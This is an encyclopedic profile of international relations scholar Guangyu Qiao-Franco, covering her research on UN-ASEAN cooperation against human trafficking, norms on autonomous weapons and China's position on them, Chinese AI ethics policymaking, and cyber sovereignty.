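# Guangyu Qiao-Franco: career and research, from Southeast Asian regional governance to military AI norms

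## Education and research on human trafficking in Southeast Asia

Guangyu Qiao-Franco is an Assistant Professor of International Relations at Radboud University in Nijmegen, the Netherlands. She studies how international norms and policies on the military use of artificial intelligence develop, especially initiatives from the Global South (broadly, the developing countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America). Her earlier research was on Southeast Asia and how the United Nations (UN) and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) came to work together against human trafficking.

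Some terms recur throughout her work. A norm is a shared understanding of what conduct is appropriate, whether or not it is law. A practice is a regular way of doing something, such as designing a weapon, training its operators or negotiating about it. An autonomous weapon system selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention.

Qiao-Franco took her bachelor's and master's degrees at Fudan University in Shanghai and her doctorate at the University of Melbourne, according to her Radboud University staff page, *Dr G. Qiao-Franco (Guangyu)*. At Melbourne she worked in the Asia Institute and signed her early papers "Guangyu Qiao". She has kept her interest in Southeast Asia, and her profile at the Leiden Asia Centre, a Dutch research centre, *Guangyu Qiao-Franco*, lists ASEAN regional governance alongside military AI, AI ethics and Chinese foreign policy.

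### How a UN policy reaches ASEAN

Trafficking in persons means recruiting or moving people by force, deception or abuse of power to exploit them. *Trafficking in persons in Southeast Asia* (2025), a fact sheet from the ASEAN-Australia Counter Trafficking Program, divides the definition into an act (such as recruiting or transporting someone), a means (such as threats, fraud or abduction) and a purpose (such as forced labour, sexual exploitation or the removal of organs). ASEAN, a regional organisation that decides by consensus, uses the same definition as the UN. How it came to do so is a question about policy transfer, in which one place or body takes up, and often alters, a policy made elsewhere.

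In *Policy transfer from the UN to ASEAN* (2019), Qiao and Nana Oishi, her colleague at the Asia Institute, set out to explain that process. The existing framework for studying policy transfer centred on states, so it was a poor fit for ASEAN, a regional organisation that acts through its members. They therefore added two theories from international relations. Institutional collective action deals with the conditions under which separate authorities find it worthwhile to act together, and regime complex theory deals with fields in which several institutions cover the same problem and none ranks above the others.

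In their account, the transfer takes two steps. The policy first passes from the UN to the individual member states. The members then bring to ASEAN their national versions of the policy, which may differ a good deal, and combine them into a regional one.

Qiao and Oishi name several ways a policy can be transferred at either step. In lesson drawing, officials study a policy elsewhere and adopt the parts they think will work at home. Emulation is closer to copying an accepted model. Coercive transfer happens under outside pressure, for instance when a donor attaches conditions to its money.

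The consensus rule matters most at the second step. Every participant has a veto, so a negotiation can end without an agreement. *Can ASEAN offer a useful model?* (2021), a study of how ASEAN's chair brings members together, starts from this risk. Qiao and Oishi conclude that the rule limits the regional result to the lowest common denominator of national preferences. Suppose that nine governments would accept protection for trafficked people up to level 7 on some scale, and a tenth only up to level 3. The regional level would be 3. It would stay there if the nine moved to 9, but would rise to 5 if the tenth moved to 5.

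That minimum can therefore change, and Qiao and Oishi stress that people and organisations working on trafficking can change it by influencing what governments learn, copy or accept under pressure. Members can also work outside ASEAN. Governments and other stakeholders compare ASEAN with the other bodies that deal with trafficking and take each problem to whichever is best placed to solve it, a practice Qiao and Oishi call forum-shopping. An issue missing from ASEAN texts may have been taken to another body, so its absence is weak evidence that nobody wanted to act on it.

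### The UN protocol and the ASEAN convention

The UN adopted its trafficking protocol, often called the Palermo Protocol, on 15 November 2000, and it entered into force on 25 December 2003. By then, ASEAN had issued a declaration on transnational crime (1997) and a plan of action (1999), but it had no binding treaty on trafficking. These dates come from the notes to Yusran's (2017) legal assessment, *The ASEAN Convention Against Trafficking in Persons*.

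By August 2016 all the members except Brunei had joined the protocol, but their domestic laws differed. Human Trafficking Search's *ASEAN & ACTIP*, an undated comparison, found that only Malaysia, the Philippines and Thailand had clauses protecting trafficked people from punishment. Indonesian law set out detailed procedures for care and support, while Cambodian law had no express provisions on victim support. International reports cited by Yusran generally class Singapore, Brunei and Malaysia as destination or transit countries, Cambodia, Indonesia, Myanmar, the Philippines, Laos and Vietnam as source countries, and Thailand as both a source and a destination. Source and destination countries have different reasons to want a treaty and face different burdens under it.

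ASEAN adopted its Convention Against Trafficking in Persons, Especially Women and Children, on 21 November 2015. All member states had to agree on the text, but only six had to ratify the convention for it to take effect. The Philippines deposited its ratification on 6 February 2017, and the convention entered into force in March.

The convention uses the international definition without weakening it, which seems to conflict with the lowest-common-denominator argument. Nearly all ASEAN members had already accepted that definition when they joined the protocol, which helps to explain why they could agree on it. The limits of consensus are easier to see in the convention's obligations. Yusran describes them as a mixture of hard and soft, which she regards as a growing trend in ASEAN treaties and a way to attract ratifications, and she calls for a stronger compliance mechanism. Such a text is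 roughly what one would expect when any government can refuse to agree.

*Can ASEAN offer a useful model?* treats the rules and customs of the ASEAN chairmanship as a way to reconcile competing positions. If this is right, the outcome probably depends on who chairs and how, as well as on the most reluctant member.

### A climate principle that stayed the same

Qiao-Franco next studied what ASEAN does with UN ideas in climate policy. The principle of common but differentiated responsibilities, part of the 1992 UN climate convention, holds that all states share a duty to protect the climate but do not all owe the same effort. Its interpretation has varied in international negotiations since then. In *ASEAN’s role expectations and the diffusion of common but differentiated responsibilities principle*, however, Qiao-Franco (2020) found that its meaning hardly changed within ASEAN.

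This result is unusual in the study of how norms spread. Amitav Acharya's *How Ideas Spread*, a well-known account of ASEAN, argues that local actors typically rework a foreign norm until it fits their "cognitive priors", the beliefs and identities they already have. Acharya calls this localisation and considers it more common than outright acceptance or rejection. Qiao-Franco also uses cognitive priors, but in her case they kept a norm unchanged. These priors were the "ASEAN Way" of cooperating and the members' deep-seated wish for economic development.

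Those beliefs, together with what the members had learned, shaped what they expected of ASEAN. They expected it to help them exchange information and smooth relations with one another, and to amplify their voices in negotiations with the outside world. Qiao-Franco explains that the 1992 version of the principle suited both roles because it let each government set national measures by its own priorities and gave all of them a better position when bargaining with states outside the region over who should cut emissions and who should pay for adaptation. ASEAN's reading of the principle came to differ from the UN's because it stayed the same while the international debate changed.

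The explanation relies on roles and shared beliefs and gives individuals little part. Kolmaš and Kolmašová (2023), in *How individuals shape informal institutions*, studied rival interpretations of the same principle in the Global South and treated individuals, along with flexible institutions, as crucial to whether a norm spreads. Both explanations can hold, since somebody has to voice the expectations that an organisation then meets, but researchers would need different evidence to examine each. Michal Kolmaš later co-wrote *Understanding International Relations in the Indo-Pacific* with Karmazin and Qiao-Franco, in which they ask whether the Indo-Pacific is a real regional community or a strategic invention.

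### The 2021 essay on trafficked people's agency

Qiao-Franco's work with Oishi explained how ASEAN acquired a definition of trafficking. Her 2021 essay for Melbourne Asia Review, *Rethinking human trafficking in Southeast Asia to better reflect survivors’ agency*, criticises that definition, along with most of the policy and research of the previous two decades, for presenting trafficked people as passive victims in need of rescue. She accepts that many suffer terribly, but she considers people whose decisions and movements someone else completely controls to be extreme cases and probably a small fraction of the total. Most, she argues, are migrants who wanted to leave, face some degree of debt and bad working conditions, and bargain with recruiters and employers as best they can.

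She draws on survivors' accounts and other scholars' fieldwork. Maria, a survivor from the Philippines, knew that overseas workers had been killed and abused but went anyway: "If I had stayed, who would feed my family?" Laura Cordisco Tsai and colleagues interviewed survivors in Cambodia, many of whom had sent money home to parents, siblings or children and did not regard themselves as abused. Diana Wong, Michele Ford and others describe a "revolving door" through which migrant workers move back and forth between legal and illegal status, and between forced and voluntary work, because contracts are short and legal migration is expensive.

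From this Qiao-Franco's essay moves to transnationalism, the study of people who travel and keep up contacts across borders on a sustained basis. Researchers in that field have mostly looked at regular migrants. Qiao-Franco argues that trafficked people belong in it too:

- Economically, they send money home, for example through the *hundi* system, in which a migrant pays an agent in Thailand and a partner agent in Myanmar pays the family.
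- They also pass on skills and ideas, such as sewing or new views of gender roles, which scholars call social remittances.
- Some organise politically. Stephen Campbell found Burmese workers in Thailand, including some in conditions equivalent to trafficking, taking collective action over long hours and harsh conditions.

The essay's practical focus is what happens after a rescue. Agencies and service providers decide who counts as a victim and who may enter a shelter. Tsai's interviewees reported tight limits on their movement, little contact with their families and little say in how long they stayed, and some went back to their home countries against their will. Most had left home to earn money for relatives, so a shelter that stops them from earning can hinder their recovery. Qiao-Franco would keep border security and victim protection, but she also wants fewer legal restrictions on labour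 migration, easier work permits, a ban on recruitment fees, wage protection and complaint procedures. For survivors, she recommends support like that offered by the International Organization for Migration (IOM) in Thailand, such as small-business finance and job counselling, and she wants agencies to consult survivors when designing these programmes.

The evidence shows that many trafficked people make choices under pressure and keep their ties to home, but it is much weaker on how many do. Qiao-Franco warns that reliable data are scarce because the trade is hidden, and her figure of 17,171 people from the Asia-Pacific includes only those whom the IOM rescued or assisted between 2002 and 2019. Her criticism is also open to a legal objection. The definition of trafficking covers fraud, deception and the abuse of "a position of vulnerability", so a person can decide freely to migrate and still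 be a victim in law. Her argument is stronger against the way agencies apply the definition than against its wording.

Denney (2023) made a related criticism of the region's policies in *Beyond a criminal justice response to human trafficking in Southeast Asia*, writing that governments and agencies accept the need for prevention and protection but rely disproportionately on prosecution. Qiao-Franco goes further and criticises protection as well.

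### The 2023 book

Qiao-Franco returned to these institutions in her book *UN-ASEAN Coordination* (2023), published after she had joined AutoNorms, a research project on autonomous weapons. The book examines how the UN and ASEAN coordinate policy, which scholars had rarely studied although the two organisations often deal with each other. She added theories of norm diffusion (how shared understandings spread) and institutional interaction (how one organisation's rules and decisions affect another's) to the ideas of policy transfer and regime complexes used in the 2019 article. She drew on 79 interviews with key participants in trafficking policy across Southeast Asia, and her history of regional governance begins in the early 1980s.

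The 2015 convention is the turning point in that history. The chapter on the years before it describes how policymakers treated trafficking as a transnational crime and conflated it with sex trafficking. The next chapter follows the negotiations towards a broader understanding. Yusran cites press investigations from 2014 and 2015 that reported forced labour on Thai fishing boats and about 4,000 foreign fishermen stranded on remote Indonesian islands, examples of what the narrower view left out.

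Lau, in *Voluntarism and Regional Integration*, calls ASEAN's work on trafficking a "least-likely case" for effective cooperation, because scholars generally regard ASEAN as a weak institution and trafficking is difficult even for strong institutions to address. In an endorsement on the publisher's page for Qiao-Franco's book, Oishi attributes the success of ASEAN's coordination with the UN to trust built at both the regional and the international level. In another endorsement, Leslie Holmes, also of the University of Melbourne, praises her explanation of why the two organisations coordinate more closely on trafficking than in other policy areas. Endorsements are promotional, and Oishi co-wrote the earlier article, so they help to identify the book's argument but are weak evidence that it is right.

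If the most reluctant government sets the limit, something has to persuade it to accept more. The 2019 account leaves this unexplained, and trust in neighbouring governments and UN officials could plausibly explain it. Interviewing the people who took part is a sensible way to look for that trust, though participants in a negotiation that produced a treaty may remember more goodwill than there was. The interviews are also evidence only about how governments made policy, not about whether fewer people were trafficked afterwards.

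According to the comparative-law study *International Law and Regional Norm Smuggling*, the European Union and ASEAN developed fundamentally different regimes against trafficking although both drew on the Palermo Protocol. This finding is compatible with the process Qiao-Franco and Oishi described, in which a region's members first absorb a UN policy at home and then bargain over a common version. Two regions with different members and decision rules should end up with different regimes, even if both started from the same protocol. Qiao-Franco's work thus offers a reason for the divergence on the ASEAN side. The two accounts would conflict only if "success" in the book meant faithful reproduction of the UN model, and the lowest-common-denominator argument shows that it did not.

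## The AutoNorms project and China's position on autonomous weapons

Qiao-Franco's work on ASEAN dealt with norms that governments had negotiated and written down. She moved into military AI through AutoNorms, a project to identify norms that develop without negotiation. Ingvild Bode, a professor of international politics at the University of Southern Denmark in Odense, led the project from August 2020 to July 2025. The European Research Council funded it with a grant of €1,499,759 (Ruigrok, 2026, *How AI is reshaping the rules of war*).

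### How practices make norms

Scholars of international relations usually look for new norms in public forums, where states present positions and negotiate texts. In *Weaponised artificial intelligence and use of force norms*, Bode (2020) proposed also studying how people develop, test and deploy weapons. Suppose an army buys an air defence system that proposes targets and gives its operator a few seconds to refuse. Engineers design the screen around that interval, instructors train soldiers to work within it, and the next buyer expects the same. The people involved now treat a few seconds as normal, even though no government has declared that this is enough time.

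Bode chose China, Japan, Russia and the United States because they had invested most in weaponised AI or had the most advanced AI and robotics industries. In each country the project was to examine four settings:

- In the military setting, the promise of speed and stealth favours autonomy, while ideas of courage and honour, and a reluctance to let machines decide to kill, count against it.
- The transnational political setting covers the UN debates and the groups that try to influence them, such as the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots.
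- The dual-use setting is civilian research with possible military uses. Bode's example is the self-driving car, whose technology may not transfer easily from a highway to an urban battlefield.
- Popular imagination includes films, other fiction and news images. Bode contrasted Western stories of robots that turn on their masters with Japan's complex affinity for them.

The project's report for the period to January 2025, published on CORDIS (the European Commission's research database) as *Transforming Norms Research through Practices*, adds France and India to the list. Its main finding is that the norm emerging from practice gives people a reduced role in specific decisions to use force, and that those involved regard this role as appropriate.

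The best evidence comes from air defence. Bode told Ruigrok that operators sometimes have as little as ten seconds to approve or reject a target, which is hardly enough time to check it independently. Meaningful control would require an operator to understand how the system selects targets, know what is happening around it and be able to question its output.

However, a short decision time shows only a habit. For the habit to be a norm in Bode's sense, people must also consider it appropriate, and the project can cite states' statements to the UN as evidence of this. For example, American delegates have presented the Phalanx and Aegis air defence systems as models of appropriate interaction between people and machines. This is good evidence for one state and one class of weapon, but it is harder to establish whether other armed forces share the norm.

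### Qiao-Franco's role in the team

Qiao-Franco covered China for AutoNorms as a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Southern Denmark's Center for War Studies. She had joined by 2022, when the *Journal of Contemporary China* published her AutoNorms article with Zhu on Chinese AI ethics. In February 2023 the university advertised a China post starting that August, probably because she was leaving for Radboud. The advertisement, *Postdoctoral fellow in the ERC Starting project AUTONORMS*, gives a fair idea of the work. It called for research on Chinese practices in military, dual-use and popular imagination settings, at least two peer-reviewed articles, and near-proficient Mandarin.

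She stayed with the project after she changed universities. The author note to Qiao-Franco and van Beek (2025), in *China's Strategy for Global AI Governance*, lists her as an assistant professor at Radboud and a senior researcher of AutoNorms. She also took part in AutoPractices, which ran from June 2024 to December 2025 and looked for ways to strengthen human control by changing practices from the bottom up.

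She and her colleagues divided the subject among themselves. Hendrik Huelss, senior researcher until July 2023, wrote with Bode on theory and on the European Union, and their book *Autonomous Weapons and International Norms* appeared in 2022. Anna Nadibaidze studied Russia. Tom Watts, of Royal Holloway in London, worked with Bode on air defence, loitering munitions (drones that circle an area before striking) and American debates. Qiaochu Zhang worked with Nadibaidze and Bode on a 2024 review of AI in military decision-making.

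### The UN talks

States have discussed lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) since 2014, and in a formal Group of Governmental Experts since 2017. Such groups have prepared negotiations for new law in the past. This one agreed on eleven non-binding guiding principles in 2019 but had stalled by early 2023, according to *Prospects for the global governance of autonomous weapons* (Bode, Huelss and colleagues, 2023). Many states wanted a ban or a treaty, while a smaller number rejected any such measure.

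The CCW works by consensus, as ASEAN does, so the least willing state can again limit the result. Unlike most ASEAN members, which started from a shared definition of trafficking, CCW members have no agreed definition of LAWS. A government can therefore support a ban and still protect its own weapons if the definition excludes them.

### Which weapons China's definition leaves out

In December 2016 China called for a binding protocol on LAWS like the existing one on blinding laser weapons. Its next position paper, in April 2018, did not repeat that call, although the Chinese delegation asked for a ban days later, as Lawfare noted at the time. The 2018 paper defined LAWS by five features. The table lists each feature with an example of a weapon that lacks it.

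| Feature | What China means by it | A weapon without it |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | A payload sufficient to kill | A drone that only jams radios |
| Autonomy | No human intervention or control during the entire task | An air defence system whose operator can veto targets |
| Impossibility of termination | Nobody can stop the device once it has started | A drone that chooses its own targets but obeys a recall signal |
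| Indiscriminate effects | It kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets | A munition that attacks only tanks |
| Evolution | It learns from its surroundings and expands its functions beyond human expectations | Any weapon whose software stays fixed after delivery |

A weapon must have all five features to meet China's definition, as Gerald Mako stresses in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross would call a drone an autonomous weapon if it searched a district, classified someone as a fighter and killed that person without any human decision. China's definition would exclude the same drone if an operator could have called it back, or if it had learned nothing since it left the factory.

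Such a ban does not appear to cover China's own weapons. Bode and colleagues list three Chinese loitering munitions, the CM-501, CH-901 and WS-43, that can reportedly fly autonomously and identify and locate targets. The definition excludes these munitions if their crews can abort an attack. It also requires indiscriminate effects, which narrows it further. The laws of war already forbid weapons that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians, so a ban on these terms would largely repeat existing law.

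There is a case for a tight definition. In its working paper, China (2022) argued that the technologies behind LAWS also have civilian uses, and that a broader discussion would raise more concerns and make any outcome less likely. An online post, *China's position on autonomous weapons*, quotes an unattributed text, worded much like the AutoNorms publications, that reports interviews with Chinese delegates. The delegates did not consider the definition narrow because they expected weapons with no human oversight to appear soon, especially in advanced countries such as the United States. Their expectation answers the doubt about autonomy but does not explain why a weapon should also have to be unstoppable, indiscriminate and able to evolve before states ban it.

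### The 2023 article with Bode

In *Weaponised Artificial Intelligence and Chinese Practices of Human–Machine Interaction*, published in the *Chinese Journal of International Politics*, Qiao-Franco and Bode (2023) examine why China supports a ban on autonomous weapons but defines it so narrowly. They argue that China has no single view. People working in the economy, science and technology, defence and diplomacy have different practices, which lead to different understandings of how much people should control and how much a machine may do alone. The official position is ambivalent because these practices influence it in conflicting ways. The narrow definition also keeps a ban from covering uses of AI that China considers "beneficial".

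The team's three-country comparison and Qiao-Franco's later report with Annelotte van Beek contain examples from each area.

**Economy.** China's economic interests favour a narrow definition of autonomous weapons. The industrial plan Made in China 2025, issued in 2015, presented AI as the next source of growth. Image recognition and autonomous navigation have civilian as well as military uses, so a ban that covered the underlying technology would threaten an industry in which the government wants China to lead. American restrictions on chip exports, which began in 2015, give officials another reason to resist international limits on technology.

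China's science and technology policy provides arguments for both autonomy and restraint. State plans, above all the New Generation AI Development Plan of 2017, encourage research that makes machines more autonomous. From 2019, China also issued principles and guidelines meant to keep civilian AI under human control. Bode and colleagues left open whether these civilian restraints would extend to the armed forces, and Bode still considered the question open in 2026.

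China's 2019 defence white paper describes a move towards "intelligentised" warfare, in which algorithms and automation give an advantage. The armed forces and arms makers have therefore developed uncrewed systems for land, sea and air. But Chinese analysts have watched American forces defeat Iraq in 1991 and use drones across the Middle East after 2001, and many consider the United States the leader in this technology. If China believes it is behind, it may want a ban on the most advanced American weapons while it catches up on the rest.

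China's support for a ban on autonomous weapons sets it apart from Russia and the United States and brings it closer to the many Global South states that want a treaty. Chinese diplomats have warned that technologically advanced states could use such weapons to "start a war or pursue hegemony". But AutoNorms researchers who observed the expert group's meetings saw no clear urgency from the Chinese delegation to obtain a binding treaty.

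One strength of the explanation is that it need not assume bad faith. Officials in different parts of a large state can sincerely want different things, and a position paper has to satisfy enough of them. But the explanation could fit almost any outcome. One could credit the diplomats' practices if China had backed a broad ban, or defence if it had rejected every ban. To rule anything out, the account would need evidence of how officials settled their differences, such as which ministry asked for the condition that nobody can stop the weapon, and who objected.

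### China compared with Russia and the United States

Qiao-Franco co-wrote the three-country comparison with four others, and its pages on China draw on her articles with Bode and with Zhu. The three states protect their freedom to develop weapons in different ways. Russia says that existing law is sufficient and that it is premature to discuss new rules. The United States has required "appropriate levels of human judgment" since a 2012 Pentagon directive, a standard it describes as flexible and dependent on context. China accepts the idea of a ban but limits what it would cover.

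Bode and colleagues conclude that states wanting a treaty should be prepared to leave the CCW. They could go to the UN General Assembly, as supporters of the 2013 Arms Trade Treaty and the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons did, because a two-thirds majority can be enough there. They could also set up a separate forum, as Canada did for landmines and Norway and Ireland did for cluster munitions. The major developers would probably stay out, but Bode and colleagues argue that a treaty would still make the weapons harder to justify morally and politically.

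This recommendation is in tension with the project's premise. If norms grow out of what the main developers and users do, a treaty that none of them signs would not change the practices that produce those norms. Bode and her co-authors partly concede this when they write that new principles will have to engage with the norms that practices have already set.

The same five researchers later wrote "Algorithmic Warfare: Taking Stock of a Research Programme" (2024), a survey of the field in the journal *Global Society*.

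### The American factor and deliberate ambiguity

Qiao-Franco and Bode look for the causes of China's position mainly inside China, while Zeng (2025), in *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, emphasizes the influence of the United States. Much of the AutoNorms work is consistent with Zeng's emphasis. The three-country comparison attributes Chinese support for a ban more to fear of stronger adversaries than to fear of machines escaping human control.

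If American power were the main cause of China's position, the position would change with American policy, and Chinese institutions would broadly agree on it. If competing domestic practices were the main cause, those institutions would disagree even while relations with Washington were steady. Bode told Ruigrok that China has sought more room to develop these systems as its relationship with the United States has changed. American power therefore seems to better explain why the position shifted over time, while domestic practices seem to better explain why it contains a contradiction at any one moment.

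Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson (2026) present a harder challenge in *China and the Ethics of Military AI*, which maps Chinese debates in official, military and academic sources. Like Qiao-Franco, they found that people in China actively argue about the ethics of military AI, but they also found that Chinese actors use ambiguity strategically to balance international cooperation against national security. On their reading, the ambivalence is partly deliberate, whereas Qiao-Franco and Bode explain it as a product of competing practices.

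The definition's history gives some support to the strategic reading. China kept its five criteria through the 2025 talks, according to the Lieber Institute, although the technology and domestic AI policy changed a great deal after 2018. An accidental compromise would probably have come under more pressure to change. Both accounts could be right if officials reached the wording through compromise and kept it because it was useful.

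Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson identify two other principles in the Chinese debate. One is that ethics should rest on each state's sovereignty rather than on universal rules. The other is that human control means control led by the Communist Party. The second matters for any search for common ground because "human control" in the UN debate usually concerns whether a person makes a real judgement about a particular attack. A weapon could be firmly under the Party's command and still leave no one time to make that judgement.

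### What public documents can show

Much of the evidence about China's position comes from documents intended for outsiders. AutoNorms researchers read official papers, manufacturers' press releases and technical brochures, and compared military systems with similar civilian ones. They also attended UN meetings and spoke informally with diplomats and experts, but they could not observe Chinese military exercises.

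Such material is good evidence of what the government wants others to believe, and changes in wording from one paper to the next can reveal a change of policy. Procurement records add evidence of what the armed forces are trying to buy. For its report *China's Military AI Wish List*, CSET (2026), a research centre at Georgetown University, examined thousands of requests for proposals that the Chinese military published in 2023 and 2024. However, a request does not prove that anyone delivered a working system.

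None of these sources shows how long a Chinese operator has to reject a target, or whether operators ever do. This is a serious gap for AutoNorms because, in its theory, norms are found in such routines. Bode's research on air defence benefited from friendly-fire accidents, because people then spoke more openly and more reports appeared. China also discloses very little about the legal reviews of new weapons required by the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The case that China's diplomatic position is ambivalent is strong, but the claim that Chinese practice has reduced human control is more of an inference from the design of the weapons and from experience elsewhere.

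### China's position in 2026

China now says that states should prohibit "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which are those that meet all five criteria, and regulate "acceptable" ones, which are the rest. For acceptable weapons, it asks for "appropriate" human involvement, which in practice is closer to supervising a system than to approving each attack.

China still supports a binding treaty in principle, but in October 2025 it told a UN General Assembly committee that negotiations should begin "when the conditions are mature", meaning after states agree on definitions and scope. On 6 November, 156 states in the committee backed a resolution urging the expert group to finish its work on the elements of a treaty. The United States and Russia voted against it, and China abstained. Later that month, in a paper for the CCW's members, China (2025) described its part in the talks as constructive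 and wrote that military AI should comply with international humanitarian law and minimise collateral casualties.

In March 2026 Mako, writing for the Lieber Institute, found no new Chinese working papers and no change in rhetoric that year, and expected neither soon. The chair of the expert group told a 2026 session that China was among six countries paying for ten delegates to attend, according to a United Nations transcript (2026). This support does little to limit China's freedom of action. The group works by consensus, so China's condition that members first agree on definitions allows any member, including China, to postpone a treaty indefinitely.

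## Studies of AI ethics, cyber sovereignty and video games

CORDIS lists three articles among AutoNorms' results in which Qiao-Franco studies places outside treaty talks where people form their views of AI. One is about the people who write China's AI ethics policy, another about states that want governments to control the internet, and the third about players of military video games.

### Communities of practice

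The first two articles use the concept of a community of practice, a group of people who develop shared understandings by working together on the same matter. For example, a committee might have to write a standard for labelling AI-generated video. An official might want every clip marked to stop rumours from spreading, an engineer from a video platform might point out that users can crop out a visible label, and a law professor might ask who is liable when they do. After a year of drafts, the members would agree on what an adequate label is and share a vocabulary for discussing it, and anyone who joined later would have to learn both.

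Working together makes a group a community of practice, whereas an epistemic community consists of experts who already share a body of knowledge and use it to advise governments. *Communities of Practice in World Politics* (2024), the introduction to a special forum in the journal *Global Studies Quarterly*, distinguishes communities of practice from epistemic communities and from related concepts such as networks and regimes. It also examines how communities of practice build the norms of global governance from the bottom up, a question close to AutoNorms' own. Bode applied the concept to autonomous weapons in the same volume.

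To show that a community exists, a researcher needs some evidence that its members came to see the matter differently because they worked on it together. Regular meetings are not enough, because negotiators can meet for years and learn little except which points the other side will not concede.

### Who makes Chinese AI ethics policy

China's views on the ethical risks of AI were changing by the early 2020s. In *China's Artificial Intelligence Ethics*, Qiao-Franco and Zhu (2022) say that earlier research had not fully explained this change. They attribute it to a relatively stable group of people from government, academia and private companies, who learn from one another as they solve particular problems. Government actors lead the group and actively cultivate it. The article came out online in December 2022 and in print in 2024, so citations give either year.

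Her co-author, Rongsheng Zhu, was a non-resident fellow at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy when writing about international talks on AI in *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI* (Xiao and Zhu, 2024). The centre listed the ethics article among its research reports, and Qiao-Franco and van Beek name it as an institution active in Chinese debates on AI policy. Zhu therefore seems to have worked close to the community that the ethics article describes, which probably helped in understanding that community but also made it harder to criticise.

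The 2025 report by Qiao-Franco and van Beek draws on the article and identifies many of the participants. In 2019 the Ministry of Science and Technology set up an expert committee to write an ethical framework for AI research. Its members include scholars from Tsinghua and the Chinese Academy of Sciences as well as officials. A national committee on information security standards, which has dealt with deepfakes, includes people from SenseTime, Tencent, Xiaomi and other companies. Less formally, ministries commission research from universities, the industry association reports regularly on what firms need, and prominent experts can send recommendations directly to the officials drafting a rule.

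China's science ministry and its Ministry of Industry and Information Technology generally prefer looser rules on AI, since they are responsible for research and industry. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which oversees online content, prefers stricter ones. A public backlash against a particular use of AI usually brings tighter controls, while foreign competition encourages looser ones. Qiao-Franco and van Beek call the resulting approach "prudent but accommodative", meaning that regulators let a technology grow and write a narrow rule when a particular problem appears.

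For a draft AI law of March 2024, academics drew on the Guangzhou Internet Court's reasoning in disputes over AI and intellectual property. Under their draft, a provider that labels AI-generated content correctly would not share the developer's liability. The government had not adopted the draft by the time of the 2025 report, and expert drafts in similar fields have had very different outcomes.

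Foreign readers may also misunderstand some of the terms the participants use. In *A community-of-practice approach to understanding Chinese policymaking on AI ethics*, a talk about the article, Qiao-Franco (2023) noted that privacy, fairness, justice and inclusiveness appear in Chinese policies much as they do in Western ones but have different connotations and philosophical assumptions. The 2025 report puts more weight on similarity, and attributes the overlap between Chinese and foreign rules partly to Chinese academics and business people meeting their foreign counterparts more often than officials do. Both accounts can be true, since shared terms spread more easily than the assumptions behind them.

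### The state's role and its limits

Qiao-Franco and Zhu, like many writers, describe Chinese AI regulation as driven by the state, but in their account the state governs partly by bringing people together and learning from them. Qiao-Franco and van Beek add that Communist Party leaders set the general direction and do not seem to intervene in the details. Cheng and Lim (2025), in *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China’s AI Development Path*, summarise the view of the other writers, who see the government as using AI to entrench its power through surveillance, control and co-optation.

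A state that selects the participants can also influence which objections they raise. *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives*, a 2021 report by the Berlin research institute MERICS, found that genuine concern for AI ethics in China coexists with the use of AI for mass surveillance and ethnic profiling. A government-led community could learn a great deal about deepfakes without ever discussing how the police use AI. Qiao-Franco and Zhu's explanation is therefore more convincing for consumer technology, where companies and regulators need each other's knowledge, than for the state's own use of AI.

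It is also difficult to show that learning took place. The committee lists and published rules in the 2025 report are good evidence of who took part and when policy changed. But if an official relaxes a rule after hearing from Tencent, the published rule would be the same whether the official understood the technology better or simply gave in. Successive drafts, with the comments that led to each change, would help to distinguish the two.

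Since 2022, China's AI policy has moved from general principles towards procedures. The Cyberspace Administration issued interim rules for generative AI in 2023. According to Digital Watch's *China AI ethics draft translated by Georgetown’s CSET*, draft trial measures would require companies, universities and medical institutions to conduct ethics reviews of AI work that may endanger health, dignity, public order or sustainability. Li, in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, describes another set of guidelines as China's first comprehensive guidance on ethics throughout an AI system's life. The State Council's plans for 2023 and 2024 included a general AI law, but by April 2025 economic problems had taken priority. In June 2026, the Stockholm institute ISDP still described Beijing as trying to speed up innovation while preserving political stability and Party control.

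### Cyber sovereignty

In *An Emergent Community of Cyber Sovereignty* (2024), Qiao-Franco moved from studying cyber sovereignty in domestic policy to studying it in diplomacy. Cyber sovereignty is the idea that each state should have authority over the internet within its borders. EU Cyber Direct's *How China promotes cyber sovereignty* reproduces a popular definition, which describes it as the right of countries to choose their own cyber development path, regulation and internet policies, and to take part in international governance "on an equal footing". China Daily's *Sovereignty in Cyberspace* (2020) calls it the extension of national sovereignty to cyberspace.

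The main alternative to cyber sovereignty is the multistakeholder model, in which companies, engineers and civil society groups share decisions about the internet with governments. If a government ordered a network to block a foreign news site, for example, supporters of cyber sovereignty would regard this as an internal matter, whereas under the multistakeholder model users and network operators also have a legitimate say in how the internet works.

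China promotes its view in several forums. McKune and Ahmed (2018) point to its guidance of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (a security body that includes Russia and several Central Asian states), its creation of the World Internet Conference, and its argument that sovereignty benefits developing countries in particular. Thomas-Colquhoun (2025) traces the Shanghai organisation's version to the Chinese model of internet control and the Russian notion of a national "information sphere". Qiao-Franco and van Beek add the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency in which governments have a larger role than in most standards bodies. China contributes roughly $6.6 million a year to the agency's budget. This evidence suggests that China is at the core of the group, with Russia and other members of the Shanghai organisation closely aligned and developing states more loosely attached.

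### How the community draws its boundaries

Qiao-Franco's article examines whom a community of practice lets in. She found that as the community around cyber sovereignty expanded, it repeated the existing division between the Global North and the Global South, a process she calls the reproduction of boundaries. In her view, earlier research on communities of practice had paid too little attention to what core members do to draw such boundaries and to the history behind their choices.

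She gives two reasons for the pattern. First, when others strongly contest a community, its members need credibility, so they are likely to deliberately copy a way of drawing boundaries that worked before. China has long presented itself as a fellow developing country, and appealing to the South on internet policy continues that approach. Second, diplomats tend to turn out of habit to the partners they have always worked with.

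Core members do this through what Qiao-Franco calls brokering and gatekeeping. Brokering means connecting different practices so that a potential member can join, while gatekeeping means keeping others out. For example, if a government has little interest in censorship but wants its own data centres and software industry, a broker can present sovereignty as the right to build them.

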